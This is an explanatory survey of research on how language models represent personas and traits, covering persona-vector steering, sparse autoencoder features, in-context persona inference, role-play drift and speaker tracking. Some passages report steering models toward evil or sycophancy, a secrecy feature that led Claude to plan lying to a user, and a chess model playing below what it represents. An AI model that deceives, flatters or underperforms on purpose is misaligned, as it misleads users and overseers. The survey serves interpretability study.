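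*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives chat models a growing list of first-person statements and uses their activations to estimate how far they lean towards each of several personas. Researchers can check an estimate like this against the exact posterior for Mess3 or the planted variable, but not for personas in a model trained on the web, because nobody knows each persona's prior probability or how strongly each statement should count. A probe can still show whether the estimate moves towards the right persona as the statements accumulate.

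## How large models represent character traits, and when this forms

Researchers studying large models mostly look for single traits, such as malice or a sense of humour, rather than whole speakers. If a large model stores traits separately, as a small transformer stored five hidden processes, it could combine them into new characters.

### Making a persona vector

The usual way to find a trait comes from *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To make one for evil, researchers take five steps:

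1. They write pairs of opposite instructions, one telling the model to be evil and the other telling it to be harmless.
2. They collect the model's answers to the same questions under both instructions.
3. They have another language model, the judge, score each answer from 0 to 100 for evil and for coherence. They discard answers that make no sense or don't show what the instruction asked for.
4. They record the activations at one layer for each remaining answer and average them over its tokens.
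5. They average the results over all the evil answers, and subtract the average over the harmless ones.

In symbols,

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the average activation for the evil answers and h̄⁻ the average for the harmless ones. Karvonen made the chess skill vector with the same subtraction, but Lichess had already rated the players. Here the instructions and the judge have to supply the contrast. Both groups of answers respond to the same questions, so most of what they have in common, such as grammar and topic, should cancel out.

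Researchers then steer the model as Karvonen did, by adding αv to its activations, with a negative α to suppress the trait. They can also monitor the trait during a conversation by measuring how far the activations point along v.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether such a vector changes what a model does as well as how it talks. They made a vector for altruism from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas. The model then played a game in which it received $100 and decided how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Steering away from altruism worked poorly, and strong negative steering made the model more generous again. Selfishness may therefore have a separate direction rather than being the reverse of altruism.

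### Tracing four traits through pre-training

Chen and colleagues developed their method on models that had already been post-trained, so the directions might have formed at that stage. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them in base models. They used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from throughout its training. They chose 17, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens into training, most of them near the start. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour.

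Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex instead. In one evil version of the prompt, Alex "operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm". In the matching harmless version, he has a strong ethical compass. The model then completed an unfinished sentence about him, such as one in which he finds a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. For each trait, the researchers combined 20 situations with five pairs of descriptions, and kept only the continuations that scored above 50 for both coherence and the intended behaviour. They tested the resulting vector on 20 new situations without a description of Alex, and measured how much steering raised the judge's score for the trait.

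The typical size of a network's activations changes a lot during training, so they scaled the push to match:

h′ = h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, and μ is the typical length of the activations in the model that receives the push. For three of the traits, c was 0.5 on OLMo's base checkpoints, so the push was large, at half the length of a typical activation.

The vectors first worked after about 13 billion tokens, which is only 0.22% of pre-training but about as much text as a hundred thousand novels. At earlier checkpoints, the model's continuations were incoherent or didn't show the trait, so the researchers had nothing to build a vector from. The model may have represented the traits before it could write well enough to show them.

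Steering towards evil had nearly its full effect by then, whereas steering towards humour still did little at the end of pre-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is common online and simple to express, while humour takes a command of language the model was still acquiring. This is plausible, but they leave to later work the question of which parts of the corpus produce which traits. How often the model could write in character when prompted didn't predict how well a vector would steer it. Some checkpoints that rarely managed it yielded vectors as strong as those from much later checkpoints.

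As controls, the researchers steered with random directions of the same size, and with vectors rebuilt from the same continuations after randomly shuffling which ones were labeled as showing the trait. The real vectors had three to ten times as much effect, so a large push in a random direction isn't enough to make Alex evil.

The directions changed considerably during training, mostly early on. The cosine similarity between the earliest vectors and the final ones was only about 0.3, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity much closer to 0, so the early and final vectors do share something. The text the model wrote under the evil description also changed, with more cruelty for its own sake as training went on.

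Even so, the early vectors worked on the fully post-trained assistant, though later ones worked better. This is good evidence that post-training kept at least part of each direction instead of building a new one. The whole early vector need not have survived, because with a cosine of 0.3, a push along it also moves the activations 0.3 times as far along the final vector, and that part alone may account for the effect.

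Nothing in pre-training rewards the model for making Alex cruel or polite. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take the early vectors as a sign that these directions help predict text. A more direct test would be to remove a direction and measure how much the log loss rises.

They repeated the study on Apertus-8B, which has a different training corpus. Its earliest published checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of pre-training, so it can't confirm the very early onset seen in OLMo-3. Vectors from that checkpoint onwards steered the base model, and most also steered the finished assistant. The exception was evil, which had formed very early in OLMo-3. Evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus assistant. Humour was easier to steer than in OLMo-3. The order in which traits appear, and whether they survive post-training, may therefore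 depend a lot on the model.

### What the vectors pick up

A persona vector might represent a speaker's trait, or just a subject that comes up when people with that trait speak. Some of the steered samples look more like the second. When OLMo-3 had trained on 21 billion tokens, the researchers steered it towards sycophancy and gave it a sentence in which a manager asks Alex whether a poor new process is an improvement. The model wrote that Alex's clients were all happy and loved him. The judge scored this 79 for sycophancy, although Alex flatters nobody in it. Without steering, the model had Alex guess that the new process is a good thing, which seems closer to telling the manager what he wants to hear.

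Another sample, steered towards evil, opens with Alex's advice to kill people, then moves to a different man, whose old friend shoots him in the face. It scored 91 for evil and 19 for coherence. The vector may have added violence to the text without making Alex a worse person. Random and shuffled vectors can't rule this out, because they remove the theme along with the trait. A better control would compare a malicious speaker talking about gardening with a kind one talking about murder.

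Sun and Zhang provide some evidence that a model represents who has a trait, as well as the trait itself. They made separate vectors for the model's own altruism and for how altruistic it expects others to be. When the model had to predict what another player would give, the vector for expectations changed its answers more than the vector for its own altruism. If both had represented only generosity in general, they should have changed the answers about equally.

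The vector also depends on the kind of text it comes from. For the evil trait, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried two other formats, a short dialogue in which Alex speaks and a story that the model continues. The table shows how many points each vector added to the judge's average score, which was below 2 without steering.

| Format used to make the vector | Tested on descriptions of Alex | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
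|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of Alex | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

Each vector worked to some extent on every format, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories could be due to chance. This is what we would expect from a general representation of evil, and it is hard to explain if the vectors capture only the layout or wording of the prompts. But the vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another and brought out different kinds of evil. The dialogue vector, for example, rarely produced sadism. The average effects were also modest on a 100-point scale, and scores varied widely between continuations.

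Changing the judge hardly changed the vectors. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a DeepSeek model, the new vector for each trait had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the old one. Changing the judge had a much larger effect on how strong the steering appeared. In dialogues steered with the dialogue vector, the average score for evil was about 20 with one judge and 48 with the other. People agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 91% of the time, but only on easy pairs, in which it had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70.

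A judge can also give more weight to what a model says than to what it does. Sun and Zhang had their model decide how much to pay a player it had previously harmed. As they steered it harder towards altruism, the judge's ratings tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%. They also steered the model towards forgiveness in a game about trusting someone who had betrayed it before. The model wrote at length about rebuilding confidence, which the judge rated as highly forgiving, but then sent less money than it had without steering.

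### Different vectors with similar effects

Even a vector that reliably changes behaviour may not be the direction the network itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument for this. For a small push, the model's output scores change by approximately

αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how each output score responds to each activation. Suppose there is a direction w that has no effect on the output, so that Jw = 0. Then J(v + w) = Jv, and v + w steers exactly as well as v. There are infinitely many such vectors, and no experiment that looks only at the output can tell them apart.

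Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on two chat models and five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. They added random directions at right angles to each vector and compared the outputs, which differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for one model and 0.13 for the other. By convention, a difference below 0.2 is negligible. They also made a second vector for each trait from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects never differed by more than 0.25 standard deviations.

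The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' controls show that a random direction usually does little on its own, so it isn't surprising that adding one changes little. Two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions may have the same effect because neither has much effect. But the algebra holds only for small pushes, and J differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction that does nothing in one context may have an effect in another.

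Still, the argument makes the cosine of 0.3 between OLMo-3's early and final vectors hard to interpret. If both vectors contain parts that never affect the output, the parts that do affect it could be much more similar than the whole vectors are. The same applies to the evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories.

### Features that respond to people in ordinary text

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found trait directions without choosing the traits in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

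x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point. Each direction d is a feature with strength f, and on any given token f is zero for almost all features. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active at once. Researchers find out what a feature represents by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

One feature responds to sarcastic praise, such as a character's remark that someone's brain is so big it sticks out of his ears. Another responds to flattery, including a toast to the emperor Nero. When Templeton and colleagues held the flattery feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude's own replies changed too. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude called it one of the greatest things anyone had ever said. Without the change, Claude pointed out that the saying is old.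 With a secrecy feature at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its notes to lie to the user. Marks and colleagues report that features for sarcasm also bring out sarcastic behaviour.

The autoencoders learned these features from text similar to Claude's pre-training data, with no conversations in the assistant's chat format. So a feature that responds to a courtier flattering Nero can also make the assistant flatter a user. This is better evidence than persona vectors that the model uses the same representation for its own character as for people in its training text, because finding the features didn't require instructing the model to show the trait.

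But five times the maximum is far outside the normal range, and these are individual examples, with no count of how often the change worked. The secrecy feature is also broader than a trait. It responds to passages about anonymous donations and companies under secret court orders, where nobody has a secretive personality. Strengthening the feature could easily produce a character who keeps secrets, even if it represents only the subject of secrecy.

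Another experiment examined a character's state of mind. The prompt quoted John as saying that he wanted to be alone, then began a sentence about how he felt. A feature for sadness was active before the model had written anything about sadness, and switching it off made "sad" less likely relative to "happy". The model had inferred how John probably felt from what he said, although "alone" and "sad" also often appear together in ordinary text.

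Chen and colleagues broke their vector for evil down into features from a sparse autoencoder, including ones for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. These features were active on examples of the same things in pre-training text. In that model, at least, the representation of evil seems to combine several more specific ones. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect. Representations that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find disproportionately many of them.

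### Truthfulness as a trait of authors

Joshi, Rando and colleagues applied the idea of inferred authors to truth in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). Web text mixes true and false statements without labelling them, but people who write accurately tend to share other habits, and so do people who spread falsehoods. They proposed that a model learns to recognise a truthful kind of author from these habits, and that true answers become more likely when the prompt suggests such an author.

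A probe could predict whether a model's answer would be true before the model began writing it. Fine-tuning a model on true answers about some topics also made it more truthful about others. Both results fit the proposal, but they have other possible explanations. The probe might have detected how hard the question was, and fine-tuning might simply have taught the model to put accuracy first.

Their experiment with artificial arithmetic is more informative because they controlled the training text. In that text, invented authors did some calculations correctly and others by wrong rules. A small model could extend truthfulness to cases it hadn't seen only when authors who were right about some operations were usually right about others too. This agrees with the mixture formula, since inferring that an author is truthful helps prediction only if it provides evidence about what the author will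 write next.

Later studies reach different conclusions about whether a large model's representation of truth changes with the character it is playing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested models that were made to speak as historical figures through prompts, examples or fine-tuning. The models said what the figures would have said, but their internal representations of which claims are true changed little. More thorough training in a character began to shift those representations, most clearly in larger models.

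*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the opposite result from Lampinen and colleagues, who found a direction for true and false claims that depends on the current persona. It also describes a direction, found by Gilg and colleagues, that tracks how much a model likes a task. For the default assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but for an evil persona it is strongly active for phishing.

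These results may be compatible. A model that plays someone with false beliefs has to represent what that person would say, but it can write the rest of the story better if it also represents the facts. Andreas's example model, for instance, correctly explained why Pat was wrong about the falling leaf. A model could have one direction that tracks the speaker's view and another that tracks the facts, and the one a probe finds would depend on the text used to train the probe. Joshi and colleagues' proposal requires only the first direction.

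### Particular people and characters

Millions of speakers share traits like sarcasm and honesty, so features for these traits don't show that a model represents any one speaker. Templeton and colleagues also found features for individuals, including Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln and Albert Einstein. These features respond to descriptions of the person and to related history, such as the news of Thatcher's death. A model needs such information to play Thatcher, but it could have it and still be unable to imitate her. Researchers could test for that ability by checking whether the Thatcher feature is active on one of her speeches when the text doesn't name her, and whether strengthening the feature makes the model talk like her.

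Most authors are probably too obscure to have a feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues found that the more often a concept appeared in the training text, the more likely a dictionary was to contain a feature for it. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, they would expect to need about a billion active features to find one for it. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all. They point out that the model can identify something rare by combining features. For example, it could identify New York City as a large city in New York State that isn't the capital. It could identify a minor novelist in the same way, by period, subject and temperament.

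In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had chat models answer 240 questions as each of 75 roles, ranging from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank, and averaged the activations for each role. The questions came from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of chat models' default character. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single direction, running from private individuals to large institutions, accounted for 53% of the differences between the roles. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the main direction accounted for only 31%, so larger models may distinguish roles in more ways.

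The activations might have differed only because a banker's answers use different words from a parent's. To check, Qin and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter models read identical answers after each role prompt. The roles stayed in nearly the same order, but the signal was much weaker. In a related test with matched roles, the scale of the role accounted for 94% of the variation in Qwen's activations at the end of the role prompt, after allowing for emotion and formality, but only 4% while it read the answer. In Llama, the figures were 74% and 15%. Most of the signal therefore appears just after the model reads the role, as one would expect from ordinary use of context. Steering along the direction made Llama's answers noticeably more institutional but had less effect on Qwen's.

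Danilov and colleagues studied four characters in Gemma-3-4B, a Google chat model: a janitor at a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. They used sparse autoencoders and kept the features that were consistently active and had a clear effect when used for steering. In an early layer, only five of these features set a tone, such as childlike or gritty, and only two introduced a subject, such as animals or heavy machinery. A middle layer had 48 for tone and 24 for subject, and a later layer had 36 and 42. In the middle and later layers, the four characters had more features of both kinds than the default assistant did. The model seems to build Poppy largely from features for dogs and for ways of talking, which it can also use for other characters.

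Researchers have also combined traits by adding and subtracting persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes work that did this with ten vectors, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions. But the prompts for Poppy and the World Bank president identify the speaker, whereas for most of the web pages it trained on, the model had to work out the author from the writing. The evidence that models can do this is still much stronger for small networks with artificial authors than for large models with real authors.

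## How a prompt selects a character and keeps speakers apart

A user who wants a model to answer questions as a ship's cook can put the cook's name before a colon, describe the cook in a sentence, or write a few lines of the cook's talk. In the mixture formula, all of these count as evidence about the speaker, and they are more direct than the evidence on most web pages. A name like Sherlock Holmes is strong evidence, but Jane is weak evidence because so many different Janes appear in the training text. A description works for a character nobody has written about, but the model has to infer how the character talks, which it often failed to do for the animal chatbots. Sample lines show the voice directly but may reveal little about the cook's opinions on other subjects.

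### Adding up the evidence

Sample answers are the easiest kind of evidence to count. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. Each set belonged to one persona: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, or someone who believes life has no meaning. The researchers put up to 128 questions in the prompt, answered as the persona would, then measured the probability the model gave to the persona's answer to a new question.

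They started from Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds. The odds on a persona c are its probability divided by the probability of c′, which stands for everything else. If x is the set of examples in the prompt, then

log posterior odds = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term comes from the prior and the second from the evidence, which grows as examples accumulate. The researchers also steered the model with a vector for the persona, made by the subtraction method described earlier. Their final equation, for N examples and a steering strength of m, is

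log posterior odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, and a, γ and α are constants. Steering adds the same amount whatever the examples are, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change to the prior.

The table uses invented values: b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with steering that adds 2 to the log odds.

| Examples in the prompt | Log odds without steering | Probability of the persona's answer | Probability with steering |
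|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | Over 99% |

The probability follows an S-shaped curve because the same step in log odds changes it a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. Steering towards the persona moves the curve to the left, so it takes fewer examples to reach the same probability.

Llama 3.1 8B behaved much like this. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to the model's answers at some steering strengths and used it to predict the probabilities of its answers at others. Across the five personas, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. They also used the equation to predict how many examples it would take to make the persona's answer the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97.

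This is impressive for an equation with four adjustable constants, but it tests the equation's shape more than its interpretation. The researchers fitted the prior to the model's behaviour instead of measuring it separately. They also had to assume that each new example counts for less than the one before, whereas in the two-writer example every "aye" multiplied the odds on A by nine, however many had come before. The model was therefore at best a Bayesian that updated too slowly. The equation also worked for a task with no character in it, labelling sentences from financial news with the words for positive, neutral and negative swapped around, so it describes how a model uses examples in general and can't show that the model has a mechanism specific to speakers.

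The experiment used assistant models, whose post-training had suppressed some of these personas, so the priors differ from a base model's. A yes-or-no answer is also only a very small part of a character. Steering too hard broke the pattern, and steering had no clear effect in one small Microsoft model.

### Characters the model hasn't settled on

Even a long prompt leaves a lot undecided. Shanahan and colleagues compare a model to an improvising performer rather than an actor who has studied one part in advance. In their view, the model keeps a distribution of characters that fit the text so far, which they call a superposition of simulacra. Each new piece of text narrows the distribution.

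Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks the model to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes/no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it. The model only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and several objects usually remain possible. When the person gives up, the model names one of them. If the person regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits the answers equally well, which it couldn't do if it had chosen an object at the start. They note that a model could fix its choice by writing it in a hidden monologue.

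Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested a simpler version on two recent chat models. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run that reached this point had the same text, so the model was in the same state and couldn't have chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. When asked later for their choice, the models spread their answers over all ten options. When the text did include a secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they can keep to a choice if it is in the text.

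*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument to prove that a model hosting Hangman can't be following a secret word. Suppose two secret words both fit the game so far, and the player guesses a letter that appears in only one of them. A host with a real secret would answer differently depending on the word. The model's probabilities depend only on the visible conversation, which is the same in both cases, so they are the same for either word.

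The researchers played four turns of Hangman with each model and then copied the conversation into several branches. In the first branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the clues. Four models said yes to the word they had revealed in the first branch, and only to that word, in 2% to 12% of games. When the models played patients with a secret illness, the range was 2% to 26%. When the researchers kept the models' private reasoning in the context from turn to turn, consistency in Hangman rose to between 82% and 98%, which fits Shanahan and colleagues' remark about a hidden monologue. It rose less reliably for the patients, to between 16% and 82%.

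Other tests of this idea are harder to interpret. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had 17 models think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, 2, and so on. If a model had picked a number, its ten probabilities of saying yes should add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05, because they answered no to nearly every number. But a perfect predictor of human players would also score 1 without having picked a number, since it would say yes to each number as often as people choose it. The low totals therefore show that the models predict this game badly, in addition to not having picked a number.

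Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o play a long version of twenty questions, and it contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. Even when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in more than 70% of games. Many of the contradictions must therefore come from poor comparisons, whether or not there is a secret object.

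In role-play, a character has no private facts beyond those that the text and the model's training make likely. A detective asked to name a childhood friend may give a different name each time the user regenerates the reply. But if the prompt names Sherlock Holmes, nearly every version of the detective that fits the text will be clever and live in Baker Street.

### The model's own lines as evidence

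Once the detective has named the friend, the name is part of the text, and the model will normally keep to it. In Shkolnikov's experiment, when a randomly drawn choice was added to the conversation, the models' later answers followed it about 99% of the time. A voice can become consistent in the same way, as in the two-writer example, where one sampled "aye" made the next one more likely. In *Point of Order* (2025), when models fine-tuned for the purpose simulated public meetings, a classifier often identified the speaker of a line more accurately late in the meeting than early on. Models that were only prompted drifted more.

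The same feedback can also make a model drift out of character. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven chat models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. Another model scored their knowledge of the character, their style and whether they stayed in character, and all three scores fell. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's and towards the ones they gave with no character assigned. The conversations all fitted within the models' context windows, so the character description was still part of the input.

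The decline was steeper when users made practical requests, such as for a shortbread recipe, than when they interviewed the character about its life. The evidence account predicts this, because a plain recipe could come from any assistant, so each one makes Lestat a slightly less likely author of the next reply. But something else must also contribute, because the scores fell in the interviews too, where the model had plenty of chances to produce evidence in Lestat's favour. The quality of answers to questions about the character's background also fell about equally in both kinds of conversation.

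One possible explanation is that the opening description loses influence as the conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes this idea to Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that they found this drift when a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 talked to itself. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the subject matters too. *The Assistant Axis* describes conversations of up to 15 turns with models in their default character. The models stayed close to that character when discussing code or writing, but moved well away from it when a user discussed emotional problems or asked about AI self-awareness. Conversations can evidently move a model towards its default character or away from it.

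### Two speakers in one text

In a dialogue, about half of the lines come from someone other than the character the model is playing. If that character is a cook, an angry message from the user is evidence that the user is angry, and it should affect the cook's next line only as much as it would affect a real cook. So the model needs something like a separate posterior for each speaker, and it has to track whose turn it is.

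Names before colons identify the speaker in a script, and special markers between turns do so in a chat. Danilov and colleagues looked for features at these markers that distinguished the assistant, a role-play character and a story. They discarded features that disappeared when they reworded the instruction. At the last token before the reply, 18 features remained in an early layer, 83 in a middle layer and 90 in a later one. The small chat model they studied therefore represented a good deal of information about the next speaker before generating the reply, although some of these features reflected the kind of text more than the speaker.

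The model also has to track which facts belong to whom. Suppose a text says that Alex sells beans and John sells pies. Feng and Steinhardt argue in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) that the model attaches matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to each name and its attribute. To answer a question about Alex, it looks for the attribute with Alex's tag. When they swapped the positions of the two attributes' activations, the model still matched each attribute with the right name, so the tags seem to move with the activations.

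The tag may be partly a record of order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a part of the activations that encodes the order in which names and attributes appear, and found that this part affects which attribute the model gives for each name. This fits the swapping experiment if the network writes the order into the activations before anyone swaps them. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) adds two other ways of finding an attribute, through the name itself and through a direct pointer to the answer. In a long dialogue, where the same two people keep alternating, the name is probably a better guide than order of mention. These studies are about simple facts, such as who sells pies, and models may not link a voice or a conviction to a speaker in the same way.

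The best evidence about voices comes from Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?* People tend to pick up the style of the person they are talking to, which linguists call convergence. The researchers tested 16 Gemma and Llama models, half of them base models, on two-person conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection of everyday dialogues. They gave each model the first five turns of a conversation and had it continue as one of the speakers. They then measured length, function words, repeated proper nouns and the share of new words.

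The models adapted to their partners. In every comparison, they repeated the partner's proper nouns more than a randomly chosen line did, and in 81% of comparisons they matched the partner's length more closely than the random line did. They often adapted too much, matching the partner's length more closely than the original human speaker had in 62.5% of cases. On most measures, the base models adapted more than the assistants did.

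Blevins and colleagues also tested whether the models kept the speakers apart, by comparing the first line each model wrote with each of the five turns before it. Human lines resembled the same person's earlier turns more than the partner's, so the similarity rose and fell from one turn to the next. The models' lines showed the same pattern on most measures, which means they were matching the style of the speaker they had replaced as well as the partner's. Proper nouns were the exception, because the models strongly favoured names from the most recent turn.

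This is good evidence that models use the alternation of turns, but it isn't quite evidence that they model each person separately. In a radio interview, one speaker asks short questions and the other gives long answers, so a model could get the length right by tracking the roles. Some of the apparent convergence is also accidental. The largest Llama base model used fewer words like "some" and "many" than people did, whether or not the partner had just used one. Since most lines contain none of these words, a model that rarely uses them will often match its partner.

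Blevins and colleagues suspect that convergence comes from pre-training on documents that often have a single author. If so, some of it is sensible prediction, because a novelist writes both sides of a conversation and one character's way of talking is evidence about how the other will talk. The same inference would be a mistake in a chat, where the other speaker is a separate person.

Sometimes the separation between speakers fails completely. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of AI agents with different roles, mostly in business transactions. In some combinations of model and setting, up to 70% of conversations ended with an agent abandoning its role and mirroring its partner. This usually happened after seven or more turns. Models trained to reason at length still did this in about a third of conversations.

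### What copying can explain

Much of this behaviour could come from a simpler mechanism, the induction heads that can complete "Mr." in Riechers and colleagues' artificial text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) describes how they work. Induction heads are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens. They depend on another kind of head that records, at each token, which token came before it. When a token appears again, the induction head uses those records to find what followed it the first time, and makes the same continuation more likely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models but works on the same principle.

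Suppose the cook's first line begins with "Aye, well". When the cook's name and colon appear again, an induction head can find the earlier occurrence and make "Aye" more likely, without any representation of who the cook is. This copying would account for catchphrases, the layout of a script, the reuse of a partner's proper nouns, and much of a voice's consistency once it has started. It would also help keep two speakers apart, because the words that followed the cook's name differ from those that followed the captain's.

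Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads do much more than literal copying and play a major role in learning from context generally. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) cast doubt on this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They disabled different heads in 12 models and tested the models on tasks with ten worked examples. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples have in common. Disabling function-vector heads seriously hurt performance. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads hurt performance about as little as disabling random heads, provided the few heads that did both jobs were left intact.

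Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) went further in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* and discouraged copying during training. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. For one model, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, or 31.7% of all tokens. At the end of training, that model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In a shorter run, ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

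The researchers then gave both models tasks that the models couldn't solve by completing a pattern, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo".

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary model | Model discouraged from copying |
|---|---|---|
| Standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| No example shares the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model that was bad at copying did about as well as the ordinary model on the standard test, and better when the examples couldn't contain the answer. Copying seems to have made the ordinary model wrongly repeat answers from the prompt. The main results come from one training run per model, and both models were small and got most answers wrong. Still, the results show that a model can learn to use context in more flexible ways without first becoming good at copying.

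Copying from the prompt is least able to explain how a character answers a question unlike anything in the prompt. From the start of the conversation, when there were no earlier lines to repeat, Luz de Araujo and colleagues' models played Lestat much better with a description than without one. But Lestat is famous, so the models could have drawn on *The Vampire Chronicles*. The animal chatbots are clearer evidence, because when Aardvark gave a country's calling code, neither the code nor the habit of giving one was in the prompt.

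The persona questions of Bigelow and colleagues fall somewhere in between. The persona's answer was yes for half of the statements and no for the rest, so a model that always gave the same answer would have been right only half the time. To do better, a model had to relate the new statement to the earlier ones. It could still have done this by finding the most similar earlier statement and repeating its answer, which is a looser kind of copying than induction heads perform.

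Ruling out copying leaves the possibility that role-play is ordinary use of context. The function-vector heads make it harder to distinguish the two. Researchers extract a function vector by averaging activations over prompts that share a task, much as they make a persona vector by averaging over answers that share a trait. The network may handle playing the cook like any other task, with "answer as the cook would" in place of "name the capital". None of these experiments tested whether the heads that carry a task also carry a speaker. A researcher could check by disabling the function-vector heads and asking the cook about something the prompt never mentioned.

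## Where the imitation differs from the person imitated

A ship's cook who never learned trigonometry will get a question about sines wrong. A model playing the cook may write the same wrong answer even though its network represents the right one. The reply alone doesn't show whether the right answer is represented, and ordinary conversation makes it hard to measure what the cook or the model knows. Chess makes this easier, because players have ratings and a computer can check every move.

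### A chess model that plays below its knowledge

*Playing Dumb* examines Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human chess moves, including bad ones. Karvonen's chess model had to infer the players' strength from their moves, but Maia-2 receives their ratings as part of its input. The study can therefore show how a network behaves when given a player's strength, but not whether it could have inferred that strength from the moves. The researchers kept the position and the network's parameters the same and changed only the rating, in 11 steps from below 1100 to 2000 or more.

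In each of more than a million collected positions, Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. Given a low rating, the network may represent the position less completely, for example by failing to register that the queen is under attack. Or it may register the attack just as well but give it less weight when choosing a move.

To find out what the network represents, the researchers trained linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces and the safety of the king. A program can check the board to determine whether each concept applies, so the correct answers are known. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and for a typical concept their accuracy varied little across ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others, with a small loss of accuracy.

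This counts against the idea that a low rating makes the network lose information, but it isn't very surprising, because Maia-2 processes the board before the rating has any effect, and the rating then changes only what the transformer layers attend to. The probes also can't show that the information is in a form the network could use to pick a move.

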